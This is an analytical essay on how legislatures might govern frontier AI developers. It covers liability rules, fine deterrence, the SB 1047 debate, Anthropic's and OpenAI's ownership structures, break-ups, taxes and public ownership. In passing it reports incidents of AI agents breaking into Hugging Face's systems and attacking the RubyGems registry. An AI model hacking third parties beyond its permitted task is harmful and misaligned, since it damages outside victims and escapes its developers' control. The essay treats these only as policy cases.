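| Product liability for bad design | The design was unreasonably dangerous and caused the harm | The company pays if a feasible, safer design would have prevented it |
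| Strict liability | The company's AI caused the harm | The company pays |
| Compulsory insurance | Whatever the underlying liability rule requires | The insurer pays if the company would have had to |

If Hugging Face sued OpenAI under the main American hacking statute over the agents that broke into its systems in July, it would have to prove intent, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the break-in. Stanciuc quotes Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warning that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it and leave nobody liable.

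Hugging Face would probably do better with a negligence claim, which doesn't require intent. Broadband Breakfast noted that OpenAI was running a test that prompts models to look for advanced ways to break into systems. A company that does this can foresee that a model might hack somebody if it gets out. Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, argues more generally that a developer that can't predict every output is still responsible for known kinds of failure, in a paper described in The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*.

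Hugging Face would still have to show that OpenAI's precautions were unreasonable, and OpenAI holds most of the evidence. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from AI, raised this objection to fault-based rules in Europe. American courts can order a company to hand over documents, but the claimant then needs experts who understand them. Courts also often refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, which may be the only losses a hacked company has.

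Under strict liability, a company must pay for harm it causes even if it was careful. A model state bill from July 2026 would let victims recover damages without proving negligence, a defect or the absence of human control (Future of Life Institute, 2026). But it covers only catastrophic harms, so Hugging Face could not recover damages under it.

Even under strict liability, the victim has to know whose AI did the damage. In May, somebody attacked RubyGems, a software registry, with hundreds of packages. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), independent researchers later blamed a swarm of OpenAI agents, partly because some package names contained "oai". OpenAI said it was investigating. Without such clues, a victim may be unable to identify anyone to sue.

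The developer may also blame the business that was using its agent. Dickinson Wright reports that one large provider's new terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a contract can determine whether the provider or the customer bears a loss, but it doesn't bind people who never signed it. The Future of Life Institute also proposes voiding contracts that force others to cover a frontier developer's liability.

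### When a fine is large enough to deter

A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if

p × F ≥ G

where F is the penalty, p is the probability that officials discover the violation and collect the penalty, and G is what the company gains by breaking the rule.

A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, about OpenAI's size, takes in $1 million, the RAISE Act's maximum fine for a first violation, every ten and a half minutes. Suppose that skipping a required step lets it launch a model one week early, which adds 1% to that week's revenue. Ignoring costs, G is about $9.6 million. A $1 million fine would deter the company only if p were at least 9.6, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1. Even if it were certain to be caught, the company would come out about $8.6 million ahead.

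The Great American AI Act, the draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June, would cap fines at $1 million per violation per day. The maximum fine for a violation lasting a week would be $7 million, still less than the $9.6 million gain from launching early. If the violation continued after the launch and officials had a 50% chance of catching it, the expected fine would exceed that gain on the twentieth day. But if the company kept earning an extra 1% for as long as it broke the rule, the fine would never exceed the gain, because 1% of its daily revenue is $1.37 million, more than the maximum daily fine.

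Here is how the penalties compare for the same company:

| Maximum penalty | Amount | Time to earn it | Largest gain it deters if p is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 10.5 minutes | $0.5 million |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | 32 minutes | $1.5 million |
| Great American AI Act draft, one violation for 30 days | $30 million | 5.3 hours | $15 million |
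| AI Kill Switch Act, ordinary penalty for 30 days | $60 million | 10.5 hours | $30 million |
| AI Kill Switch Act, defying an emergency order for 30 days | $600 million | 4.4 days | $300 million |
| EU AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover | $1.5 billion | 11 days | $750 million |

A fixed fine loses force as a company grows. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day, which Biometric Update judged in October 2025 to be enough to "bite even the sector's largest companies". That now looks optimistic, since it is 0.7% of Anthropic's revenue. Between the end of 2025 and July 2026, a $1 million fine shrank by about 86% as a share of that revenue. A fine set as a percentage of turnover, as in Europe, rises with revenue.

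Small fines can still work for duties that cost little to meet. If filing an honest incident report costs $100,000 in staff time, a $1 million fine deters a company from skipping it as long as the chance of being fined is at least 10%. But an honest report may also delay a launch or frighten a customer, which can cost the company far more than $100,000.

The size of p depends partly on who can sue. Under the June draft, the US attorney general could seek the penalties, and state attorneys general could do so in some circumstances, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). State lawsuits would make a federal administration friendly to the industry less of an obstacle. The draft also provides for injunctions, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). These court orders to comply can take away the gain itself.

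### When the harm is larger than the company

Damages have one big advantage over fixed fines, which is that they grow with the harm. But they stop growing, for practical purposes, once the company has nothing left. If an accident has probability q, does harm H and the company can pay at most W, the company's expected bill is

q × min(H, W)

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and its developer could pay at most $50 billion. A precaution that removed the risk would be worth $10 billion to society (1% of $1 trillion) but would save the developer only $500 million (1% of $50 billion). If the precaution cost $1 billion, a developer that cared only about money would skip it, even though the benefit to society is ten times the cost. The developer's calculation would be the same if the possible harm were ten times worse.

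A company with a high stock market value may still be unable to pay for a catastrophe it causes. Most of Anthropic's value of $1.75 trillion, for example, is an estimate of future profits, and much of that would disappear if the company's model caused a catastrophe. Shareholders normally wouldn't have to cover the unpaid damages, because they can lose only what they invested.

Compulsory insurance makes more money available for victims and can encourage developers to take care before harm occurs. An insurer that expects to pay claims has a reason to inspect developers and charge careless ones more. The Price-Anderson Act, for example, requires American nuclear operators to carry private insurance and to pay into a shared pool after a serious accident. Together these provide roughly $16 billion. The act caps the industry's liability at that amount, so Congress would have to decide who pays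 for any damage above it.

AI is harder to insure than most things. Insurers set prices from past losses, and there are few from AI so far. They also rely on most customers not having an accident in the same year, but a single flaw in a widely used model may harm thousands of businesses on the same day. A legislature could require $50 billion of cover and find that no insurer would sell it, and the requirement would then work as a ban.

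Courts could instead charge companies extra for near misses, when the companies can still pay. If a breach did no harm but had a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the developer would owe $1 billion for the risk it took. The logic is sound, but a jury would have to estimate that probability, and nobody can do so with much confidence.

### SB 1047 and the turn to disclosure

California nearly enacted a liability law before any of these incidents. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) describes it as the first state or national bill specifically about extreme risks from frontier models. The bill would have created new liability for developers whose models caused or materially enabled "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It would also have required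 developers to be able to shut down their models, and cloud companies to monitor customers who were developing AI.

The state's attorney general could have sought penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation that did harm or created an imminent threat to the public, and up to 30% for later ones. The maximum rose with that cost. For a model that only just met the bill's $100 million threshold, it was $10 million for a first violation, ten times the RAISE Act's maximum.

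The bill divided the industry and the Democratic Party. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor who used to work at Google, argued that developers of a general-purpose technology couldn't know what the bill required of them. Representative Nancy Pelosi opposed it and Elon Musk defended it. Myrow reported these positions in *California could be the first state to require standards for powerful AI*, an NPR report from before the 2024 veto. Some news indexes misdate the report to December 2026, but California has no such bill awaiting signature now.

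Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, thought the bill didn't go far enough because developers should be strictly liable for harm. Strict liability would partly answer Ng's objection, since a company that must pay whether or not it was careful doesn't need to guess what a court will consider reasonable, though Ng would presumably have liked it even less than the bill.

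Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their cost and size rather than by how risky their uses were.

The next round of state bills emphasised disclosure, which Phillips-Robins and Singer attribute partly to the fight over SB 1047. Wiener's SB 53 left out SB 1047's liability for critical harms. The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred releases with an "unreasonable" risk of disaster, but the final act lets the company decide whether to release a model. As a result, someone harmed by a frontier model would still depend on general law written before such models existed.

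### Liability returns to Congress

By then, Congress was considering bills both to expand and to limit developers' liability. In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed shielding developers from claims over errors by doctors, lawyers and other professionals who use their AI, if the developers published how their systems work. The Independent's *AI companies could soon be protected from most lawsuits* notes that reckless developers would have had no protection.

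In September 2025 Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products. Individuals, groups and attorneys general could sue over design flaws, missing warnings, broken warranties or unreasonably dangerous defects (FedScoop, *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits*). A claimant who blamed the design would have to show that a reasonable alternative was feasible, which is hard for an outsider. The bill would help claimants by allowing circumstantial evidence when defects ordinarily cause that kind of harm (Mondaq, *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*). Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft of March 2026 would go further by not requiring an alternative design if the existing one is "manifestly unreasonable" (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*,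 2026).

The break-ins of 2026 turned attention to agents. At a hearing he held on the Hugging Face breach on 30 September, Senator Josh Hawley argued that AI developers should pay for faulty products as other manufacturers do (Krishnan 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). The next day he and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make developers civilly and criminally liable if they failed to build reasonable safeguards into an agent that they knew, or had reason to know, could hack (MeriTalk, *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*). The bill deals with the problem of intent but leaves room to argue about what is reasonable.

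Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, also from October, would remove that argument too. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, writes that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, and Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

The SAFE AI Act draft combines liability with safety standards and a power to block models. Hashim and colleagues report that it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A developer could no longer escape liability by showing that nobody had told the agent to do what it did. The third parties would include victims like Hugging Face, which never had a chance to negotiate a contract. How strict the clause is will depend on whether a developer can defend itself by proving that it took reasonable care. The sponsors' November outline also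 promised civil penalties and would let states adopt stronger protections (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

None of these proposals is law, and the White House may not accept the stricter ones. In March 2026 it recommended against open-ended liability and against holding developers responsible for misuse by third parties, according to The Fulcrum's summary. This is technically compatible with Bessent's position, because an agent acting on its own is not misuse by a third party.

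Courts have settled little so far. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that a mother could pursue product liability claims against a chatbot company over her son's death, but did not decide who was liable. According to Drug & Device Law (2025), a legal blog, no court had decided liability in the chatbot cases as of December 2025. California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack is three weeks old.

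The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault easier to prove. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses how recent incidents have revived calls for a replacement. A separate directive that treats software as a product is due to apply from 9 December 2026, but it compensates only individuals, so a company in Hugging Face's position couldn't use it.

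### Can liability replace a regulator?

The case for relying on lawsuits is that politicians don't have to understand the technology. Thinkable Review's *Why We Must Tackle AI through Laws, not Bureaucratic Regulations* argues that politicians needn't decide whether safer training or better-sealed test environments would prevent the next breach, because if they make the right people liable, those people will look for the answer. This is an advantage while officials lack reliable tests, and liability also covers dangers that nobody thought to put in a statute.

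This argument supports negligence less strongly than strict liability. Under negligence, a judge or jury still has to decide what a competent developer would have done, and they may know less than a regulator and may decide years later. Strict liability avoids that question, but a developer that pays for all the harm from a model and receives only part of the benefit will hold back some models that would have done more good than harm.

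Liability also affects what companies write down. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that thorough documentation reduces the legal exposure of responsible developers. That is plausible under negligence, where records of careful testing are a defence. Under strict liability, careful testing is no defence, and the records might help a victim prove which model caused the damage. A legislature that chooses strict liability therefore has a greater need to make incident reports compulsory.

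Courts can issue orders as well as award damages, so the usual objection to lawsuits, that they come after the harm, isn't always true. Florida has asked for an order that would bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. But a judge who grants such an order has to decide which guardrails are good enough, and liability was supposed to make that expert work unnecessary.

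In its June blueprint, OpenAI accepts liability for severe harms, with no blanket exemption for companies that follow the rules. The Institute for Security and Technology calls this the backstop that would give the company's other duties consequences, but notes that the blueprint states it only as a principle. A workable rule would have to specify who must prove what and how much money a developer must have available. Those questions have reasonable answers for a hacked company or a leaked database, and a large developer can afford to pay for that kind of harm. After an engineered pandemic, the developer would be bankrupt and many of the people with a claim would be dead, so a legislature that takes that danger seriously also needs the power to stop a model before the harm happens.

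## Changing who owns and governs the companies

A legislature can change who runs an AI company, whom those people answer to or how much of the industry they control. Disclosure duties, licences and lawsuits leave the same people in charge, and they can comply grudgingly, look for gaps in the law and lobby for its repeal.

| Tool | Power that moves | Who gains it | Law needed in the United States |
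|---|---|---|---|
| Break-up under competition law | Control of part of the business | The managers and owners of the new companies | Existing antitrust law, if a court finds an illegal monopoly |
| Separating cloud or chips from models | The ability to favour one's own models when supplying rivals | Rival developers | A new federal statute |
| Public-utility duties | The choice of customers and prices | A regulatory commission | A new statute |
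| Rules on votes and directors' duties | The choice of directors, and what they must consider | Shareholders, workers or public officials, depending on the rule | State company law, or a federal statute that overrides it |
| Taxes on profits, revenue or computing | Money | The Treasury | A tax statute |
| Public shareholding | Part of the profits, and perhaps some votes | Whoever manages the government's shares | A statute that provides money and sets terms |
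| Nationalisation | Everything | The government | A statute, and compensation for the owners |

### Who runs Anthropic

A law that changes who owns a company's shares may not change who makes its decisions. Anthropic is the best-documented example, because it had to publish its structure before going public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, sets out five classes of share:

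| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but at most 49.9% of ordinary votes in total | Yes |
| F (a single share) | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of ordinary votes | No |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
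| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on a few matters | No |

Ordinary votes cover almost everything shareholders decide, including the election of the directors the trust doesn't choose. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a majority of the seven founders directs the Class F share's votes, so the chief executive, Dario Amodei, needs the support of three other founders to control them. If the founders can't form a majority, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's.

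The founders also own ordinary shares, which give each of them about 1.6% of the total vote after the offering (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*). Together, the seven founders' ordinary shares and the Class F share carry about 61% of ordinary votes, although the founders own only about a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but that wouldn't weaken their control much, because a founder can give away 98% and keep a say over the Class F share, according to Lichtenberg (2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

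The founders lose control if the number of them in their joint company stays below three for 90 days. After a further 450-day transition, Anthropic cancels the Class F and Class E shares without payment, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The board then splits into three groups elected in different years, which slows a hostile takeover. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* notes that big American companies have mostly moved towards electing every director annually instead.

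The trust has five seats, one of which was empty in October. Its members, who include former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, have no financial stake in the company. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. The trust elects directors, who choose the chief executive. It can't fire Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but those directors could. No voter or elected official takes part in choosing the trustees, the directors or the chief executive.

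#### How strong is the trust?

The trust is powerful on paper, but its majority has been fragile. Anthropic announced that the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, gave the trust's directors a majority of the board. But by 7 October one of the trust's four seats was vacant, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors from the trust and three from the shareholders, with Amodei entitled to break a tie.

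Who can abolish the trust also matters. In 2024, AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that stockholders could apparently overrule or change it, on terms the company hadn't published. Gioino's *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (2026) said that in June 2026, before the filing, a large enough majority of investors could still end the trust and remove its directors. Loops found no such provision in the company's charter and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which is not public.

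The offering seems to have shifted this power towards insiders. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the trust could restrain a chief executive who had lost colleagues' support, but probably not a united company that wanted to release a dangerous model. Mowshowitz also thinks the trustees look suited to good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

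#### What outsiders can change

The filing warns that public shareholders generally can't affect the result of a shareholder vote "regardless of how they vote". Their votes matter when the founders disagree with each other, or when Delaware law gives their class a separate vote, for instance on a charter change that would damage its rights.

Shareholders can also sue. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. But in a listed company, only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth, can sue to enforce this duty. People whom a model harms can't sue under this rule unless they own that much stock. Courts also defer to nearly any informed decision by directors who have no personal interest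 in it.

Lawmakers could change all of this. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, can amend its company law by a two-thirds vote of both houses, and the amendments bind existing companies. A company that disliked them could reincorporate in another state, as Tesla did in Texas in 2024. Moving would not avoid a federal rule for all listed companies, but Congress would probably have to pass a new statute to create one, because a federal court struck down a 1988 Securities and Exchange Commission rule on shareholder votes for exceeding the agency's powers.

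The simplest such rule would be one share, one vote. It would affect far more than AI, since 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of share, according to figures Lichtenberg cites. It would also be a poor way to give the public control, because the founders and the trust would lose their special shares and power would pass to whoever owned the most stock. If Class N shares gained votes, Amazon and Google would get a say in how a competitor is run. Investors have no more duty to the public than founders do, and they may have more reason to resist a safety delay that lowers the share price.

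Changing the board seems more promising. Large German companies must give workers half the seats on their supervisory boards, though the shareholders' side can break ties. In 2018 Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed requiring American companies with over $1 billion in revenue to obtain a federal charter and let employees elect 40% of directors. A law for frontier developers could reserve seats for people a public body chooses. Those directors would see internal plans that disclosure rules don't cover. However, they would be a minority, and they would need permission to tell a regulator what they saw.

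### OpenAI and the attorneys general

State officials have more influence over OpenAI than over Anthropic because OpenAI began as a charity. Attorneys general supervise charities' assets, so OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to oppose its restructuring in October 2025, and they used this leverage to obtain conditions.

OpenAI's for-profit business became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints its whole board. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' returns. The Foundation's safety committee can halt a release even if the company's own risk rules would allow it. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before significantly changing its governance.

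These safeguards are stronger than Anthropic's in one respect, because a public official can go to court to defend them. Both attorneys general are elected, and the charity law they relied on applies to everyone. But they negotiated the conditions privately with one company, and no legislature voted on those conditions. A statute could give attorneys general similar authority over every frontier developer that claims a public purpose, including those that were never charities.

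Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor whom Gioino interviewed, doubts that OpenAI's new structure will restrain it. Nearly every director of the Foundation also sits on the board of the company it supervises, so the directors are largely overseeing their own decisions. Fried also thinks OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to loosen the agreement if its terms make going public difficult.

The old structure failed when the nonprofit's directors used it to fire OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within days. The directors most concerned about safety lost their seats, and prominent safety researchers later left. Fried concludes that the attempt to protect safety reduced it.

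Fried and Idan Reiter draw the same lesson from Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker. Its independent directors refused to renew an Israeli licence in 2021, and the parent company, Unilever, responded by giving the licensee permanent rights. Two failures are little evidence that such directors always fail, and OpenAI's might have done better if they had explained their decision. Still, both cases suggest that a board needs allies outside the company, such as a regulator who can enforce its decision if employees revolt.

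### Break-up and separation

To break up a company under American antitrust law, prosecutors normally have to prove that it gained or kept a monopoly by illegal means. Being big or having a great product is legal. A monopoly in AI models would be hard to prove because several American developers are competing at the frontier.

Even a successful antitrust case may leave the company intact. The Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020 and won a ruling in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. In September 2025 the judge restricted Google's contracts and ordered it to share some data, but refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. The department had also wanted Google to sell its AI investments, but had already dropped that demand.

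Competition authorities may also miss where the power is if they look only at models. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, argues that they should examine the whole chain, from chips and cloud contracts to the apps customers use. Ten chatbots offer little choice if they all depend on the same cloud company. Marciniak considers competition enforcement necessary but not sufficient, because people also need ways to inspect and challenge decisions by a provider they can't easily leave.

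Congress could impose structural separation by forbidding any company that sells cloud computing or chips to AI developers from owning a developer. It did something similar in 1906, when it barred railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, which stopped them from favouring their own coal mines.

A strict version of separation would make Google choose between renting out computing and building Gemini. SpaceX would face the same choice over Grok. Amazon would have to sell its stake in Anthropic, which would end the conflict of interest it had when it reported the Fable 5 jailbreak in June. The main drawback is that separation could leave fewer serious developers, because an independent Gemini would need new sources of money and computing.

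### How Congress broke up the electricity holding companies

In 1932 eight holding companies controlled nearly three-quarters of America's privately owned electricity industry. They did it through chains of companies, each owning a controlling share of the next. If every link is a 50% stake, the person at the top controls a power company *n* links down with

(1/2)^n

of the money invested in its shares. With four links that is about 6%. Anthropic's founders don't need a chain, because their Class F share has half the votes without any claim on profits.

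Holding companies charged their own power companies inflated fees for management and construction, which customers paid through their bills. State regulators could control local prices but couldn't regulate a parent company in another state. The Senate ordered a federal investigation in 1928. Four years later Samuel Insull's electricity empire collapsed, ruining many small investors.

The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 required holding companies to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission and get approval for new securities and acquisitions. From 1938, the commission had to limit each company, with some exceptions, to a single connected electricity system and remove unnecessary layers of ownership. It could also undo structures that distributed votes unfairly among investors, a power today's commission lacks over Anthropic.

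The companies fought the act in court. The Supreme Court upheld the act's registration requirement in 1938 but did not approve the break-up provisions until 1946. Investors generally kept the value of their holdings, because the parent companies sold their subsidiaries or handed out shares in them. The number of registered holding companies fell from 216 in 1938 to 18 in 1958. Congress repealed the act in 2005.

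This is good evidence that a legislature can dismantle a rich and well-connected industry without ruining it. The law's aim was more modest than creating competition. Most customers still had only one electricity supplier afterwards, but their state could now regulate it. Lawmakers could judge an AI break-up the same way, by whether it leaves companies that officials can understand and supervise.

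Two differences make the precedent less encouraging. The break-up orders took effect over two decades, whereas Anthropic's annualized revenue grew sevenfold in the first seven months of 2026. Power stations and wires can also be divided by region, but a model is a file that can be copied. Splitting a developer in two would probably give each half the same parameters and leave the country with one more frontier developer to watch. Separating cloud companies from developers would follow the 1935 precedent more closely.

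### Public-utility duties

A public utility must serve everyone who can pay, at prices a commission considers reasonable. Marciniak's criteria help decide which AI services might deserve such treatment. The danger is greatest when a service is important to economic or social life, its provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and people have no effective way to get them reviewed. Business customers can still switch between several frontier models, though at some cost. The case for utility regulation is stronger for large cloud platforms, on which rival developers depend.

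A duty to serve everyone is poorly suited to dangerous models. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos in April would count as discrimination under an ordinary utility rule. The law would need an exception, and somebody would have to decide when it applied.

Price control can also reward a company for building more than its customers need, because regulators usually set prices so that a utility earns a fair return on the capital it has invested. For an AI company, that would mean more data centres and perhaps larger training runs, so a legislature worried about the speed of AI progress should be cautious about guaranteeing such a return.

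### Taxes on AI profits

Taxes transfer money without changing who runs a company. They are easier to pass than most laws in this section, because Senate rules let some tax bills pass with a simple majority.

A profit tax raises little while companies spend most of what they earn. Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating margin of 11%, according to figures Mowshowitz reports. If the implied profit of about $1.85 billion were all taxable, the 21% federal rate would raise about $390 million. The actual tax could be lower, because companies can deduct pay in shares, an expense that adjusted profits often leave out.

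A 3% levy on revenue, a rate Amodei suggested in 2025, would have raised about $500 million from the same quarter. A revenue levy is harder to avoid than a profit tax, but companies must pay it even when they are losing money. A tax on computing would encourage developers to use less of it, but would apply to a hospital's chatbot as well as to a risky training run. Exempting the computing that serves customers would help if officials could distinguish it from training.

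### Should the government own shares?

During 2026 there was talk of the US government taking shares in AI companies. In August 2025 it had acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, paid mostly with subsidies it had already promised the company. This made the government one of Intel's largest shareholders but gave it almost no control, because it took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

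Even if the government bought every Class A share in Anthropic, it would have only 49.9% of the ordinary votes and would lose whenever a majority of the founders disagreed with it. Buying shares in OpenAI wouldn't let the government elect the board, because the Foundation does that. At Google and Meta, the founders hold most of the votes through special shares. To get control, the government would have to negotiate for it or pass a law, and a law could give it the same control without a purchase.

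Government ownership also gives officials a financial reason to regulate a company leniently. At Anthropic's first-day trading price, a 10% stake would be worth about $175 billion. If suspending a model cut the share price by 10%, the government would lose $17.5 billion on paper, which is 175 times the yearly funding that an earlier draft bill proposed for the federal office that tests models.

The corporate tax already gives the Treasury an interest in AI companies' profits, and a large public stake would strengthen it. The public also suffers if a model causes a disaster, so a government that thinks carefully about rare events should care more about safety than private investors do. A less careful government may give more weight to the share price, because a fall is immediate and certain, while nobody sees a disaster that was avoided.

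An independent fund could provide the money without most of the conflict if it held non-voting shares, paid the income to citizens and had no contact with the regulator. Anthropic has put 846.8 million non-voting shares, about 5% of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund, according to Lichtenberg. They were worth about $70 billion at the offer price. Those shares don't let anyone outside the company decide how it behaves.

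A "golden share," by contrast, gives the government power over a company without a stake in its profits, much like the Class F share. In 2025, the Trump administration took one in U.S. Steel as a condition of allowing Nippon Steel to buy the company. It carries a veto over decisions such as closing plants or moving the headquarters. Congress could require a golden share in every very large developer, with vetoes over publishing a model's parameters or selling the company abroad. A civilian regulator should hold these shares under published rules, whereas the U.S. Steel share belongs to the president, who got it in a negotiation with the two companies.

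### One public project or several companies?

Nationalisation would give the government full control of the companies, including the power to stop their AI development. A president would need authority from Congress, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize steel mills without a statute. The Constitution also requires the government to pay owners fair compensation. Buying Alphabet, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI outright would cost more than the federal government spends in a year, though it could buy only their AI businesses, or only one of the companies.

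A gentler option is a public project that companies join. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. It would begin with a pilot, grow if the pilot worked and eventually absorb the remaining frontier projects. Members would get access to advanced chips as a reward for joining. Belfield expects this to be safer and more legitimate than leaving frontier AI to big technology companies or to one state.

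The argument for a public project was partly that training would soon cost too much for almost any company. But investors have so far supplied the money. Anthropic alone had raised $141 billion by October, according to Mowshowitz. A public project would therefore have to compete with rich companies or persuade a legislature to restrict them.

The better argument is that one project is easier to inspect and has nobody to race against. Suppose each developer independently has a 5% chance of causing a serious accident in a given year. With *n* developers, the chance of at least one accident is

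1 − 0.95^n

which is 5% for one developer, 23% for five and 40% for ten. A single project would have to be more than four times as accident-prone as each of five companies to be equally dangerous overall. In reality the risks aren't independent, because companies copy each other's methods, and competition may raise each company's risk by making it hurry.

Anthropic's filing offers some evidence of that pressure. On Mowshowitz's reading, the company would accept on-site evaluators even if its rivals didn't, but would slow down only if the whole industry did. It also expects to lose to its rivals unless its AI learns to improve itself. Five weeks later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next main training run anyway. So a company can restrain itself despite competition, but competition limits how much restraint it thinks it can show without falling behind.

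The comparison is reversed for abuse of power. If one project has the only frontier models, whoever controls it can misuse them without facing anyone with similar tools. Five companies would at least check each other, and an official who wanted help with something illegal would have to find one willing to give it. A public project would also need an outside regulator. From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted commercial nuclear power and regulated its safety, and Congress split the agency in 1974 after years of complaints that it was too lenient.

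Keeping several companies while reducing the race between them is probably the better compromise, but antitrust law makes this difficult. An agreement between competitors to delay their products can look like a cartel, even if the purpose is safety. Congress could exempt agreements to slow down if a regulator has approved and published them. If approval weren't required, companies could use the exemption to hold back a cheaper product and keep prices high.

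## Does the companies' need for people make regulation easier now?

Every law described so far needs a legislature strong enough to pass it and officials who can make a company obey. One argument for legislating soon is that AI companies still depend on people, who can ask for something in return for what they supply. In steps:

1. Outsiders can govern a company through anything it needs and they can withhold.
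2. While AI cannot do most work alone, companies need staff and customers, and governments need citizens who work and pay taxes.
3. Automation shrinks those needs.
4. So the same law is easier to pass and enforce before automation than after it.

Leverage is the ability to get something from a company by withholding what it needs. OpenAI's employees showed how strong it can be in November 2023, when nearly all of them threatened to leave and got their ousted chief executive reinstated within days.

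The second premise covers several kinds of dependence, which could end years apart:

| Who depends on people | Which people | What they can withhold | What would end the dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Their own staff | Research, and silence about wrongdoing | AI that does AI research alone |
| AI companies | Customers and investors | Money | Enough profit from other automated businesses |
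| Other employers | Their workers | Labour | AI and robots that can do most jobs |
| Governments | Taxpayers | Taxable income | Revenue that comes mainly from AI companies |
| Rulers | Soldiers and officials | Obedience | AI that carries out their orders |

### Why organisations look after people

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that states and companies invest in people for two reasons. People bring in money, as taxes or profits, and they can threaten those in power, with votes or revolt. A government that relies on income tax collects more when its citizens are skilled, so it builds schools. A technology company offers high salaries and free meals because good programmers can work elsewhere. If AI does the same work for less money, governments and companies lose their financial reason to make these investments.

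Drago and Laine's evidence comes from rentier states, which live mainly on income from a resource such as oil. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had about the same resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, slightly above $8,000, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared the two countries, think rulers share this income when they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine expect AI to remove that fear as well, because a state with automated surveillance and armed drones could spot and defeat almost any uprising.

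Norway is the exception they discuss most. It gets about 30% of state revenue from oil and has saved more than $300,000 per person in a public fund. It was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it found oil. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic avoided this.

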